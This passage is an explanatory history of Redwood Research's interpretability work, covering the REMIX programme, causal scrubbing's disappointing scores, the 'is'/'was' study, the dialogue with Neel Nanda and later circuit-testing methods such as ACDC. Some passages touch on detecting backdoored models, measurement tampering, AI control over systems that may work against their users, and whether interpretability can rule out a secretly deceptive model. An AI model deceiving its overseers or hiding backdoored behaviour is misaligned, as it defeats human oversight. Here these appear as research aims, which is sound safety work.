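| Friday | Reproduce some of the results on indirect object identification |

Participants would spend the week on Redwood's own recent projects, which were unpublished when it announced the programme. The order of the exercises makes sense, because participants would see evidence for the standard account of induction heads on Tuesday and could then find out on Wednesday how much that account left out.

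The software was a library for manipulating neural networks as computational graphs. It let researchers set up complicated interventions quickly, and Nadeau and colleagues said some of these experiments would be painful and error-prone with other tools.

After the first week, participants would split their time between pursuing their own investigations, presenting their findings, and reading and criticising one another's work. A Redwood researcher described the work as a cycle of noticing something odd, forming a vague idea of what a part of the model was doing, and devising a test. The typical conclusion was "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong". Forming a hunch was often much easier than finding a test that would not reject a partly correct idea too early.

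### How the programme went

REMIX took place that winter, but the number of participants is uncertain. Redwood Research later described it as a month-long programme that first ran in the winter of 2022 to 2023, without giving a headcount or any results. In March 2023, the anonymous critics of Redwood's classifier project wrote that REMIX had brought in 30 to 50 junior people. Redwood had seen a draft of their post and sent corrections, which is some support for the figure. However, the October announcement gave the same range, and a count made afterwards would probably have given a single number, so the critics may have repeated the plan.

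Two of Redwood's leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recall that they were already much more pessimistic about the research before the programme began. Around December, halfway through the programme, the participants had a week off. Shlegeris spent part of it alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense.

It is also hard to say how much research the participants produced. In their list of Redwood's output, the critics put REMIX under training, next to MLAB, and called it a "mini-internship". They did not identify any of the six research projects on the list as a REMIX project. But they also thought that Redwood had never written up a significant share of its research, so the lack of a listed REMIX project doesn't show that the participants found nothing. Still, Redwood ran the programme partly to find out whether the indirect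 object results would carry over to other tasks and models, and unpublished explanations could not help anyone outside Redwood to answer that.

Participants' public accounts are brief. One wrote afterwards that the month had taught them that life can sometimes be ten times better. The critics passed on a comment from someone who had been through one or more of Redwood's training programmes. This person found Redwood's spending a little excessive and recalled unused servers that had cost more than $10,000 before anyone shut them down. Neither account covers whether the research went well.

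### Criticism and replies

The critics' main complaint was that the projects lacked supervision. They had heard, in conversations they did not identify, that many REMIX projects failed because they lacked experienced research mentors, and they thought these failures were predictable and avoidable. They also understood that Redwood did not intend to continue this kind of interpretability research beyond the next six months, so they doubted that the programme had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

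The number of people involved makes the complaint about supervision plausible. At its largest, Redwood's research team had 15 people, or 20 with interns, and few were senior machine learning researchers. Even 30 participants would have been twice the size of the regular team. But the critics did not say which projects had failed or how many. In a field this new, and with only a month to work, some projects would have failed under any supervisor. Wang's team had far more experienced help with a single behaviour and still left much of it unexplained.

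In a later comment, the critics estimated that as much as 25% to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone to expanding projects, including REMIX, before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. That would be about $3.5 million to $4.2 million of the $14 million Redwood had received for its own operations, but the critics did not give a separate figure for REMIX. They acknowledged that rapid growth had been easier to defend before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Until then, people in AI safety had generally believed that there was more money than good projects to spend it on. Redwood lost a promised $6.6 million grant from FTX's charitable fund.

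Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied to the critics without discussing REMIX directly. He agreed that trying to grow too quickly had been Redwood's most important error and had put pressure on managers with little experience. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times. He had worried that waiting until Redwood was clear about its research would slow its learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong.

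The best evidence in favour of Redwood's programmes comes from a member of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests what AI models can do, who told the critics that Redwood had been the group's largest single source of staff. Three employees and two people on trial had attended Redwood's training programmes, worked at Redwood or applied to work there. The comment doesn't separate REMIX from MLAB, which had run twice by then and had probably trained more people. Still, it suggests that the training had some value for AI safety even after Redwood stopped doing the research it had trained people for.

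## Why Redwood gave up interpretability research in 2023

In the first half of 2023, Redwood stopped trying to explain models by their circuits. One reason was low causal scrubbing scores. Another was a largely unpublished study by Ryan Greenblatt, which found that small language models use a great many minor rules to choose between "is" and "was".

### When the doubts began

Shlegeris and Greenblatt date their main change of mind to late 2022. The researcher who lost confidence in the causal scrubbing numbers gave a similar date, around November 2022, in his comment on Redwood Research's post. The month is probably approximate, because the REMIX announcement of 27 October already included plans for exercises in reproducing causal scrubbing results.

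Redwood was more hopeful in public. In the December post, the team said it was optimistic about using causal scrubbing on larger models and expected the method to be a big part of its future work. That same month, during the REMIX break, Shlegeris was wondering what to conclude from scores that made Redwood's understanding look poor.

In a later review of the post, Shlegeris wrote that Redwood abandoned interpretability a few months after the post came out. The anonymous critics had already heard that Redwood planned to stop when they wrote in March 2023, so Redwood had probably decided by then, even if some projects were still running.

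The scores shocked the researchers because they had thought several of these behaviours were already well understood. Greenblatt says he felt somewhat misled by the published research, which had led him to think its hypotheses were better established than they were. He acknowledges that he and his colleagues may not have read the papers carefully enough.

### The "is" and "was" study

Wang's team looked for a behaviour that would be easy to explain. Greenblatt instead picked the choice between "is" and "was", which accounts for a relatively large part of a language model's loss. Almost anything in the text can be relevant to that choice, such as a date or the tense of an earlier verb.

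He studied models with two to four layers and rewrote each one as a sum of simpler effects. Leaving aside the positions of the words, the sum has this form:

logit of "is" − logit of "was" = c + Σ f(xᵢ) + Σ g(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ h(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here c is a constant and the x's are the tokens so far. The first-order terms, f, are what each token contributes by itself. The second-order terms, g, adjust for pairs of tokens, and the third-order terms, h, adjust for groups of three.

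In an invented example, the text is `Yesterday she told us, "The problem`. The word "Yesterday" might contribute −2, which favours "was", and the opening quotation mark might contribute 0.5. But quoted speech is often in the present tense even when it is reported later, so the combination of the two might add another 2. The total is then 0.5, which slightly favours "is".

Greenblatt tried to work out what each group of terms did and which ones he could simplify or set to zero. He plotted the second- and third-order terms and read an enormous amount of web text. The number of terms was a problem, since a passage of 20 tokens contains 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five. The team wrote a lot of code to make the higher-order calculations feasible. Shlegeris now thinks the team should have considered giving up and doing something easier.

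The method worked better on language models that Redwood had built from polynomials, because a polynomial is already a finite sum of products. The exponentials and division in ordinary attention are harder to write that way.

Greenblatt found many small rules. Some added up the evidence from individual words, and others corrected the total. For instance, a model might attend slightly more to a word if it was capitalised, while another effect subtracted something from the result. The MLP layers made further adjustments that he could not describe simply. He says he got "moderately far", but he found no short way to write the rules down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

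This led him to warn more generally that researchers often find a mechanism, strengthen or weaken it, see the prediction change, and conclude that they have explained the prediction. But the experiment shows only that the mechanism is one of the causes. Suppose one mechanism adds 0.5 to a score and 45 others add 0.1 each. The first is five times as strong as any other, and doubling it would reliably raise the score, yet it supplies only a tenth of the total. A researcher who doesn't measure that share could easily mistake the mechanism for the whole explanation.

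Greenblatt thinks interpretability researchers make this mistake more likely by choosing behaviours that look simple and then dividing the model up in whatever way makes some of the parts easy to understand. The behaviours Redwood had tested with causal scrubbing were all fairly simple, so the "is" and "was" study suggested that the scores on more typical behaviours would be even worse.

The study is weak evidence for anyone outside Redwood, though, because most of it is unpublished. Others can't check whether dividing the models differently would have given a shorter explanation. Greenblatt isn't sure he worked at the right level of detail, but he doesn't think other researchers' choices were clearly better. He also warns that his results may not apply to larger models, though he suspects those are mostly no easier to explain.

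Greenblatt led a separate line of work on cumulants, a family of statistics that describe how quantities vary together. For two quantities, the relevant cumulant is their covariance, κ(X, Y), and

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + κ(X, Y).

If X and Y are independent, κ is zero and the average of their product is the product of their averages. Higher cumulants describe connections among three or more quantities that the lower ones miss. Cumulants therefore suit ARC's default assumption of independence. Greenblatt still thinks there was something interesting in the idea, but he spent too long getting the software to work and could not develop the idea much further. He now doubts that it was the right approach.

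### Easier routes to the same goals

Incomplete explanations might still have been useful. During the winter, Shlegeris tried to list the safety problems that researchers could solve only by working with a model's internals. For most of these problems, the sensible first project did not involve an explanation that a person could understand. Greenblatt recalls that there was very often an easier way to achieve whatever goal they had in mind.

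Redwood stopped working with model internals gradually. In the first half of 2023 it looked for problems where access to a model's internals should give researchers an advantage over methods that only observe its behaviour. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. The team began with elaborate methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple ones worked better. Simple methods also did best in its work on measurement tampering. Shlegeris thinks this work was a step in the right direction, but regrets that the test problems were so strange and abstract.

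Later in 2023, Redwood moved to AI control, research on how to oversee AI systems safely even when they may be working against the people using them.

Greenblatt sees some support for the change in Anthropic's later auditing games, where researchers try to find what is wrong with a model that someone has deliberately altered. In the games he knew of, it was enough to notice that certain features were active inside the model, without a detailed account of how it worked.

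### What Shlegeris and Greenblatt regret

In his review of Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris wrote that he wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations, or studied interpretability at all. He considers the negative results the main contribution of causal scrubbing. They persuaded Redwood to stop, but as far as he can tell, they have had little influence on anyone else.

Shlegeris believes that very faithful explanations of realistic models are probably infeasible, and in the podcast he and Greenblatt suggest a reason by comparing neural networks with cells. Biologists can describe much of what happens in a cell in terms of proteins, because the parts of a protein are attached to one another and interact far more strongly with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt that a network's activations form clumps like this. If the activations don't,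 any description simpler than the network's own mathematics will leave out a lot. Greenblatt thinks training might still produce structure that happens to be easy to understand.

Shlegeris also thinks Redwood should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever was there and reporting anything interesting. It could have listed the basic experiments that, surprisingly, nobody had run, and run them, starting with the simplest. Instead, it spent much of its time inventing methods and then testing them a little.

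This advice is in some tension with his other conclusion, that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. Better experiments might have produced useful findings even if complete explanations are impossible. Greenblatt has no strong view about which experiments would have been best, but he agrees that doing no interpretability would have been reasonable. Shlegeris thinks Redwood would have done better to spend the time working out how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan should contain.

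The research also made little use of what he now considers Redwood's main strength. If interpretability worked extremely well, a developer could check whether an AI system was plotting anything and decline to deploy it if it was. Redwood's leaders are more interested in what to do when a company is in a hurry, has few resources for safety and must accept untidy compromises. A project that aims to make such compromises unnecessary gives them little chance to think about them. This is a good argument against Redwood doing the work, but not against others doing it.

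Greenblatt puts more of the blame on inexperience. He says the team were not very good researchers at the time and had a poor sense of when to abandon an idea or how to get a quick first version working. To the extent that he is right, Redwood's lack of progress is weaker evidence about whether interpretability can succeed.

He also worries that Redwood has since "overcorrected" and now takes on too little research that would be obviously important if it worked. He thinks people in AI safety keep putting more effort into a few old ambitious projects, alongside many modest ones, and neglect other ambitious ideas. For example, he would like more people to try decoding the reasoning of future models that think in vectors instead of words. So he has not given up on learning what models are thinking, but he would look for high-level thoughts, probably by training a decoder instead of tracing circuits.

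### The disagreement with Neel Nanda

In December 2023, Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued about this with Neel Nanda in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Nanda was supervising junior researchers in the field and wanted ideas for their projects. The two sides disagreed less than Shlegeris's regrets might suggest. Greenblatt still called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources, and Nanda agreed that it was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability.

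Nanda was optimistic mainly because models could have been completely incomprehensible inside and were not. For example, researchers had found induction heads in models of many sizes. He accepted that these heads do other things too and that nobody fully understood them, but he took them as evidence of real structure. He also thought understanding the gist of how a model does something might be enough.

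Shlegeris replied that induction heads do not exist, in the sense of heads that "induction" explains well. He suggested that induction might be less than 1% of a full explanation of them. Nanda thought this was far too low and proposed replacing the heads with a short program that performs strict induction, then measuring how much of the lost performance returns. Shlegeris then guessed 10% to 20%, and Greenblatt agreed. Much of the initial disagreement between Shlegeris and Nanda therefore came from the choice of measure.

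Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which performs copy suppression. Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss across ordinary text, but restricting it to a more specific account of how it works preserved only 30% to 40%. Shlegeris said that explanations might need to be more than 99% complete, and Greenblatt explained why.

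His argument starts from how well even a crude model predicts text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, a weaker model has a loss of 2.1 and a strong one has a loss of 2. The strong model improves on guessing by 5 points and the weaker one by 4.9, or 98% as much. An explanation of the strong model that also scores 98% might therefore cover only the abilities the two models share. Greenblatt estimated that the real gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was about this size. If only the strongest models have the dangerous abilities, an explanation that scores 90% could miss all of them.

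Nanda found this compelling and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that explanations had to reach 99%. But he suspected that GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right, rather than because it was slightly better at everything. He also thought the tests caused some of the missing performance, since any ablation puts a model in a somewhat unnatural state. Shlegeris saw no reason to attribute the loss to the ablation when the explanation might just be wrong.

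If Nanda is right about where GPT-4's advantage lies, researchers could test their explanations directly on those cases, and Shlegeris proposed a way to do it. The researchers would choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one, then add what they had learned about the large model to the small one. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would have to include something the small model lacked. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both expected the attempt to fail. Nanda thought it was an interesting question, but was not very optimistic either.

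Greenblatt also doubted that even a complete explanation of a model could show that it was not secretly deceptive. The explanation would probably be an enormous program in which each part made sense separately, and deception might arise from how the parts interact. He did not expect such evidence to change his odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. Someone who started at 50% would still put the probability of deception at about 9%. He thought interpretability could more easily provide evidence that a model was deceptive, by helping researchers find an input that makes it misbehave.

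Greenblatt and Nanda did not settle the main questions, and both said they were sorry about that. Nanda has since moved closer to Greenblatt's view on one practical point. In the dialogue, Greenblatt recommended looking for deception with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Nanda agreed to try this first, but said he would put somewhat more trust in a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features. Nanda, who was by then running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". He wanted several different methods that would each add some confidence that a system was safe.

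### Judgements of Redwood's output

The anonymous critics of March 2023 found Redwood's research underwhelming for the money and staff time it had taken. The indirect object paper impressed them, but they thought it no better than two papers from much smaller groups. Two independent researchers had done most of the work for one, on how a small network learns modular arithmetic, and two doctoral students had written the other, on finding knowledge in a language model's activations. Redwood told the critics that it considered causal scrubbing more significant than the indirect object paper. The critics agreed that causal scrubbing was more original and addressed an important problem, but were not sure it would lead to a workable solution.

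One reader objected that the comparison did not show how much Redwood's work should have cost. The critics had said that they chose their examples from the best academic and independent research. Many other small groups produce nothing as good, and a funder can't know which two students will succeed. Nanda, who had led the arithmetic study, supported part of the critics' case by confirming that he had finished the core research alone before a senior academic joined to help with the writing.

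The adviser who had defended the classifier project made the same case for Redwood's overall output. Nate Thomas replied that most of Redwood's expected value came from the possibility that it would produce more per dollar than it had so far. The critics still estimated that Redwood could have done at least as much with $4 million to $8 million over two years, mainly by hiring or consulting more experienced researchers.

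They credited Redwood for its willingness to drop an approach that was not working, which they thought many academic laboratories fail to do. But they believed better advice at the start could have avoided some of the disruption. Several people had lost their jobs each time Redwood changed direction, and about ten had left by then, including two of the researchers behind causal scrubbing.

Some of Redwood's interpretability researchers stayed in the field. Arthur Conmy, from the indirect object team, went to Google DeepMind. Of the causal scrubbing researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso went to FAR.AI and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill went to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. All three later helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

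## How other researchers have tested circuits since 2023

After Redwood left the field, other researchers kept using parts of the two standards it had proposed. They came to routinely measure faithfulness, the first of the three criteria for the indirect object circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also includes completeness in its framework for evaluating interpretability methods, with loss recovery as one way to measure it. Causal scrubbing was harder to adopt. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments on testing methods because it often takes too much computation. Automated circuit discovery uses a much simplified version of it.

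### Removing connections one by one

Wang's team found its circuit through many rounds of path patching, choosing each experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Conmy had been on Wang's team, and his co-author Adrià Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing. They did some of the research at Redwood and credited REMIX with supporting it. Someone had also worked on an early prototype during the programme, so REMIX contributed to at least one method that other researchers took up.

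The researcher still chooses the behaviour, a set of sentences that show it, and a matching set that does not. The researcher also decides how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads and MLP layers. The algorithm, called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), then looks for the connections that matter:

1. Start with every connection in the model, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
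2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on the matching sentence.
3. Measure how much further the output has moved from the intact model's output. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next connection, leaving out everything removed so far.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives the next word w a probability of p(w) and the reduced model gives it q(w), then

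D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ q(w)),

where the sum runs over all possible next words. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise, so a reduced model gains nothing by doing the task better than the original.

In an invented example, components A and B both send the right name to the output, either one is enough, and τ is 0.05. ACDC tests A first. Removing A raises D by only 0.01, because B still supplies the name, so ACDC leaves A out of the circuit. Removing B as well then raises D by 1.2, so ACDC keeps B. If ACDC had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this kind of redundancy and confirmed that ACDC found only one of the two inputs. The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups are redundant in a similar way, so a circuit found by this kind of search is likely to fail Wang's completeness criterion.

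Conmy and colleagues wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired ACDC, and they described each step as a causal scrubbing test of a very simple hypothesis. In these hypotheses, a path through the model either matters or does not. Anything that matters keeps its activation on the original sentence, and everything else takes its activation from a single second sentence. Each test therefore takes little compute, but the hypothesis no longer includes any claim about what a component represents. Redwood could test whether a head in its bracket checker tracks the proportion of opening brackets, whereas ACDC can only find that the head's output matters, and a person has to work out why.

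### The indirect object circuit as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against several circuits already known from earlier research, including the indirect object circuit. They wrote that circuit out as 1,041 of the roughly 33,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Wang's team had mostly described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, and added the connections to and from the MLP layers.

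In one run, on 50 sentences from a single template, ACDC took eight minutes and returned nine attention heads, all among Wang's 26. Conmy and colleagues then measured, over a range of thresholds, how well the search separated connections in the answer key from the rest. The score is roughly the chance that a connection in the key ranks above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by an estimate of their effect.

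| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions (KL divergence) | From matching sentences | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Logit difference | From matching sentences | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| All predictions (KL divergence) | Zero | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

ACDC is the best of the three methods in the first row but close to random guessing in the last. It never found the negative name movers when it searched by logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it also returned heads that Wang's team had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

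ACDC might have included these extra heads by mistake, or the reference circuit might have omitted them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that their reference circuits were not completely reliable, since people had found them by hand and often reported gaps in their understanding. Wang's team already knew that its circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. A high score in the table therefore shows that a circuit matches the one Wang's team found, which is weaker evidence than a match with the model itself.

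### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned requirements much like Wang's three criteria into statistical tests. Garriga-Alonso was again a co-author. The strict versions of the tests were these:

- **Equivalence.** On a random sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The researchers allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so the circuit had to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
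- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the score of what remains should carry no information about how well the intact model does on the same sentence.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. A real connection had to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

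The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
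| Choosing a later year ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test depends on how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored 5 points too high on half the sentences and 5 points too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can therefore fail the test and still closely approximate the model. The independence result is more damaging, since it means that the heads and connections outside Wang's circuit still carry information about how well the model will do.

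The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than them even when they contained 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with those from altered sentences, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the indirect object circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead, and they concluded that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

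They could also delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about 50% of those in the later-year circuit, without making either less faithful. As they removed more of the indirect object circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily. They attributed this to complications such as the negative name movers. In the minimality test, Wang had found some use for all 26 heads but had not tested individual connections.

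### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

The 87% faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit depends on how Wang's team measured it. Miller and colleagues listed six choices researchers have to make, including which values to insert and whether to replace whole components or single connections. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

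They then varied the choices for this circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score fell when they used activations from single comparison sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence instead of only where the circuit does not use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. The version closest to Wang's actual claim, which specified both connections and positions, had a median well above 100%. The score also rose as the researchers averaged over more comparison sentences, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other.

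The result also depended on whether researchers averaged before or after calculating percentages. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Wang's team averaged first, which here would give 1.75 ÷ 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found that a few sentences in their data had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They thought researchers should report the worst cases along with the average, because the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

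Some of this variation comes from researchers asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One of its attention heads uses the positions of the letters but not their identity. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the head's input with its value on another text doesn't hurt the model's performance, and the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing it with zero destroys the information about position, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, so a researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

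This example also changes how to read the results of Conmy and colleagues, who had compared circuits found with one kind of ablation against answer keys that assumed another. When Miller and colleagues matched the two, all three search methods recovered the Tracr circuits perfectly. This does not show that the methods would do as well on GPT-2 small, which was not compiled from a known program.

### The circuit on altered sentences

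Wang's team fooled GPT-2 small by mentioning the recipient a second time, but left open how its circuit would behave on such sentences. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 200 sentences of each of three kinds:

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Recipient mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
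| Recipient mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model does worse with each extra mention, while the circuit performs almost as well as before. The test causes this difference, because ablation restricts the circuit's signal for a repeated name to the second mention of the giver. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mostly to the giver, the name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues called this "S2 Hacking", after Wang's label for the second mention of the subject.

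Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The circuits they found used all the heads in the original circuit and added connections from the extra names, with 92% of connections overlapping for the doubled recipient and 85% for the tripled one. They concluded that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". The overlap is good evidence that the model uses the same heads for a wider range of sentences than Wang's team studied. It is much weaker evidence for the original explanation, which did not include the added connections and could not account for what the model does when both names repeat.

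The circuit has also failed on less contrived sentences. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that it can fail systematically on certain types of harmless input.

### Shared benchmarks

By 2025 there were many automatic methods for finding circuits, and researchers had tested them in different ways. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them on the same four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular quantity, such as a number it has to carry from one step to the next.

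In the circuit part of the benchmark, each method either produces several circuits of different sizes or ranks every component by importance. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and scores the area under the curve, so a method does well if even its small circuits behave like the model. Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. In the other part, the features found by sparse autoencoders did no better than a model's ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark later that year, in which methods did well if they combined several searches or filtered out components with unstable effects.

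Redwood wanted a common test partly so that many people could work on interpretability at once, and the benchmark partly meets that aim. But it compares methods for locating circuits, and leaves out most of what causal scrubbing tried to check about the meaning of each part. It also relies on faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), researchers edited circuits to make pairs of equal size. In some pairs, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new examples. This happened with KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. The researchers had made the pairs by hand, so a poor search method could not be the cause. They suspected the ablation, which changes the conditions under which the circuit runs.

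One response has been to use several tests together. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, evaluates each circuit in six ways, including how it performs under different corruptions of the input and how well it transfers to other data. This makes the result less dependent on one convenient choice of ablation, but researchers still have to choose between the six scores when they conflict.

### Whether a behaviour has one correct circuit

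An answer key assumes there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A program could compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These are different algorithms with the same output, and an explanation of the network should establish which one the network uses.

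The usual tests could not single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found several parts of a network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of each part. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network perfectly under causal abstraction's test. That test can expose errors that causal scrubbing misses, so the result is a problem for both methods. The networks were tiny, though, and larger ones might produce fewer coincidental matches or many more.

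Bayat Makou and colleagues later looked for the same problem in real language models. They used ACDC to study how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They ran the search three times per model on each of four token-frequency bands, from common to rare, and on a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but those found on one band mostly worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band returned different connections that did the same job.

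The differences had come from the search, and someone who compared only the diagrams would have wrongly concluded that the models handle rare words in a special way. Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two circuits.

Miller and colleagues also found that keeping all of a chosen component's outgoing connections, instead of only those the search had selected, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Wang's team had evaluated its circuit by whole heads, which likewise keeps every outgoing connection. For that circuit, though, testing individual connections gave a higher score, so testing whole components can raise or lower a score unpredictably.

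*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This may not conflict with the result from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the words in the input and kept the method fixed. The study's main concern was that a company that gave a regulator a circuit as evidence about its model could have reported a materially different one by making other defensible choices.

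*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative sets of neurons for the same behaviour are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. It also found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

For indirect object identification, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found a much smaller set of heads than Wang's circuit of 26. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and looked for the fewest heads sufficient for the task at a threshold of 0.9 on its scale. GPT-2 small needed three. In five other models, trained from different random seeds, two heads were enough, and only one pair in each model reached the threshold. The difference shows how much a circuit's size depends on how researchers define a circuit. It doesn't refute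 Wang's result, because a few heads near the end of the model may be enough to select the name it outputs, while many earlier heads determine what those few do.

### Where an explanation holds, and how much it leaves out

Redwood could not tell from a score whether an explanation was roughly right everywhere or exactly right on only some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to tell these cases apart. One co-author was Atticus Geiger, whose group had set out the general theory of causal abstraction in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The method makes swaps between many pairs of inputs, records which swaps turn out as the explanation predicts, and divides the inputs into a region where the explanation works well and one where it does not. Researchers can then look for what the two regions have in common or report the explanation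 only for the first. Someone worried about rare failures would learn which inputs remain unexplained.

Researchers who trace circuits in much larger models have also begun to report what they cannot explain. To build the attribution graphs they published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with a substitute whose features are easier to interpret. The graphs show the substitute's errors as error terms, so the researchers can calculate how much of the influence on an answer passes through unexplained parts. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

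That figure is a judgement about prompts, so it can't be compared with a loss recovered of 25%. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. For the sentence about Mary and John, it could show that a name mover head copies "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads turned that head's attention away from "John", which was the most informative part of Wang's account.

The lack of a unique explanation matters less to someone who only wants to predict or change what a model does. Méloux and colleagues suggested adopting that goal as one response to their results. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a related change. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible, and would choose problems for their relevance to safety and measure progress on practical tasks with checkable results.

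This is close to what Shlegeris and another of causal scrubbing's authors had proposed at Redwood when they lost confidence in their scores. Nanda had debated the value of interpretability with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in 2023, so he knew their arguments, but that doesn't show that they caused the change. His team could have reached the same view from its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Redwood gave up interpretability and turned to control, while DeepMind's team continued to study the insides of models and changed how it evaluated methods.
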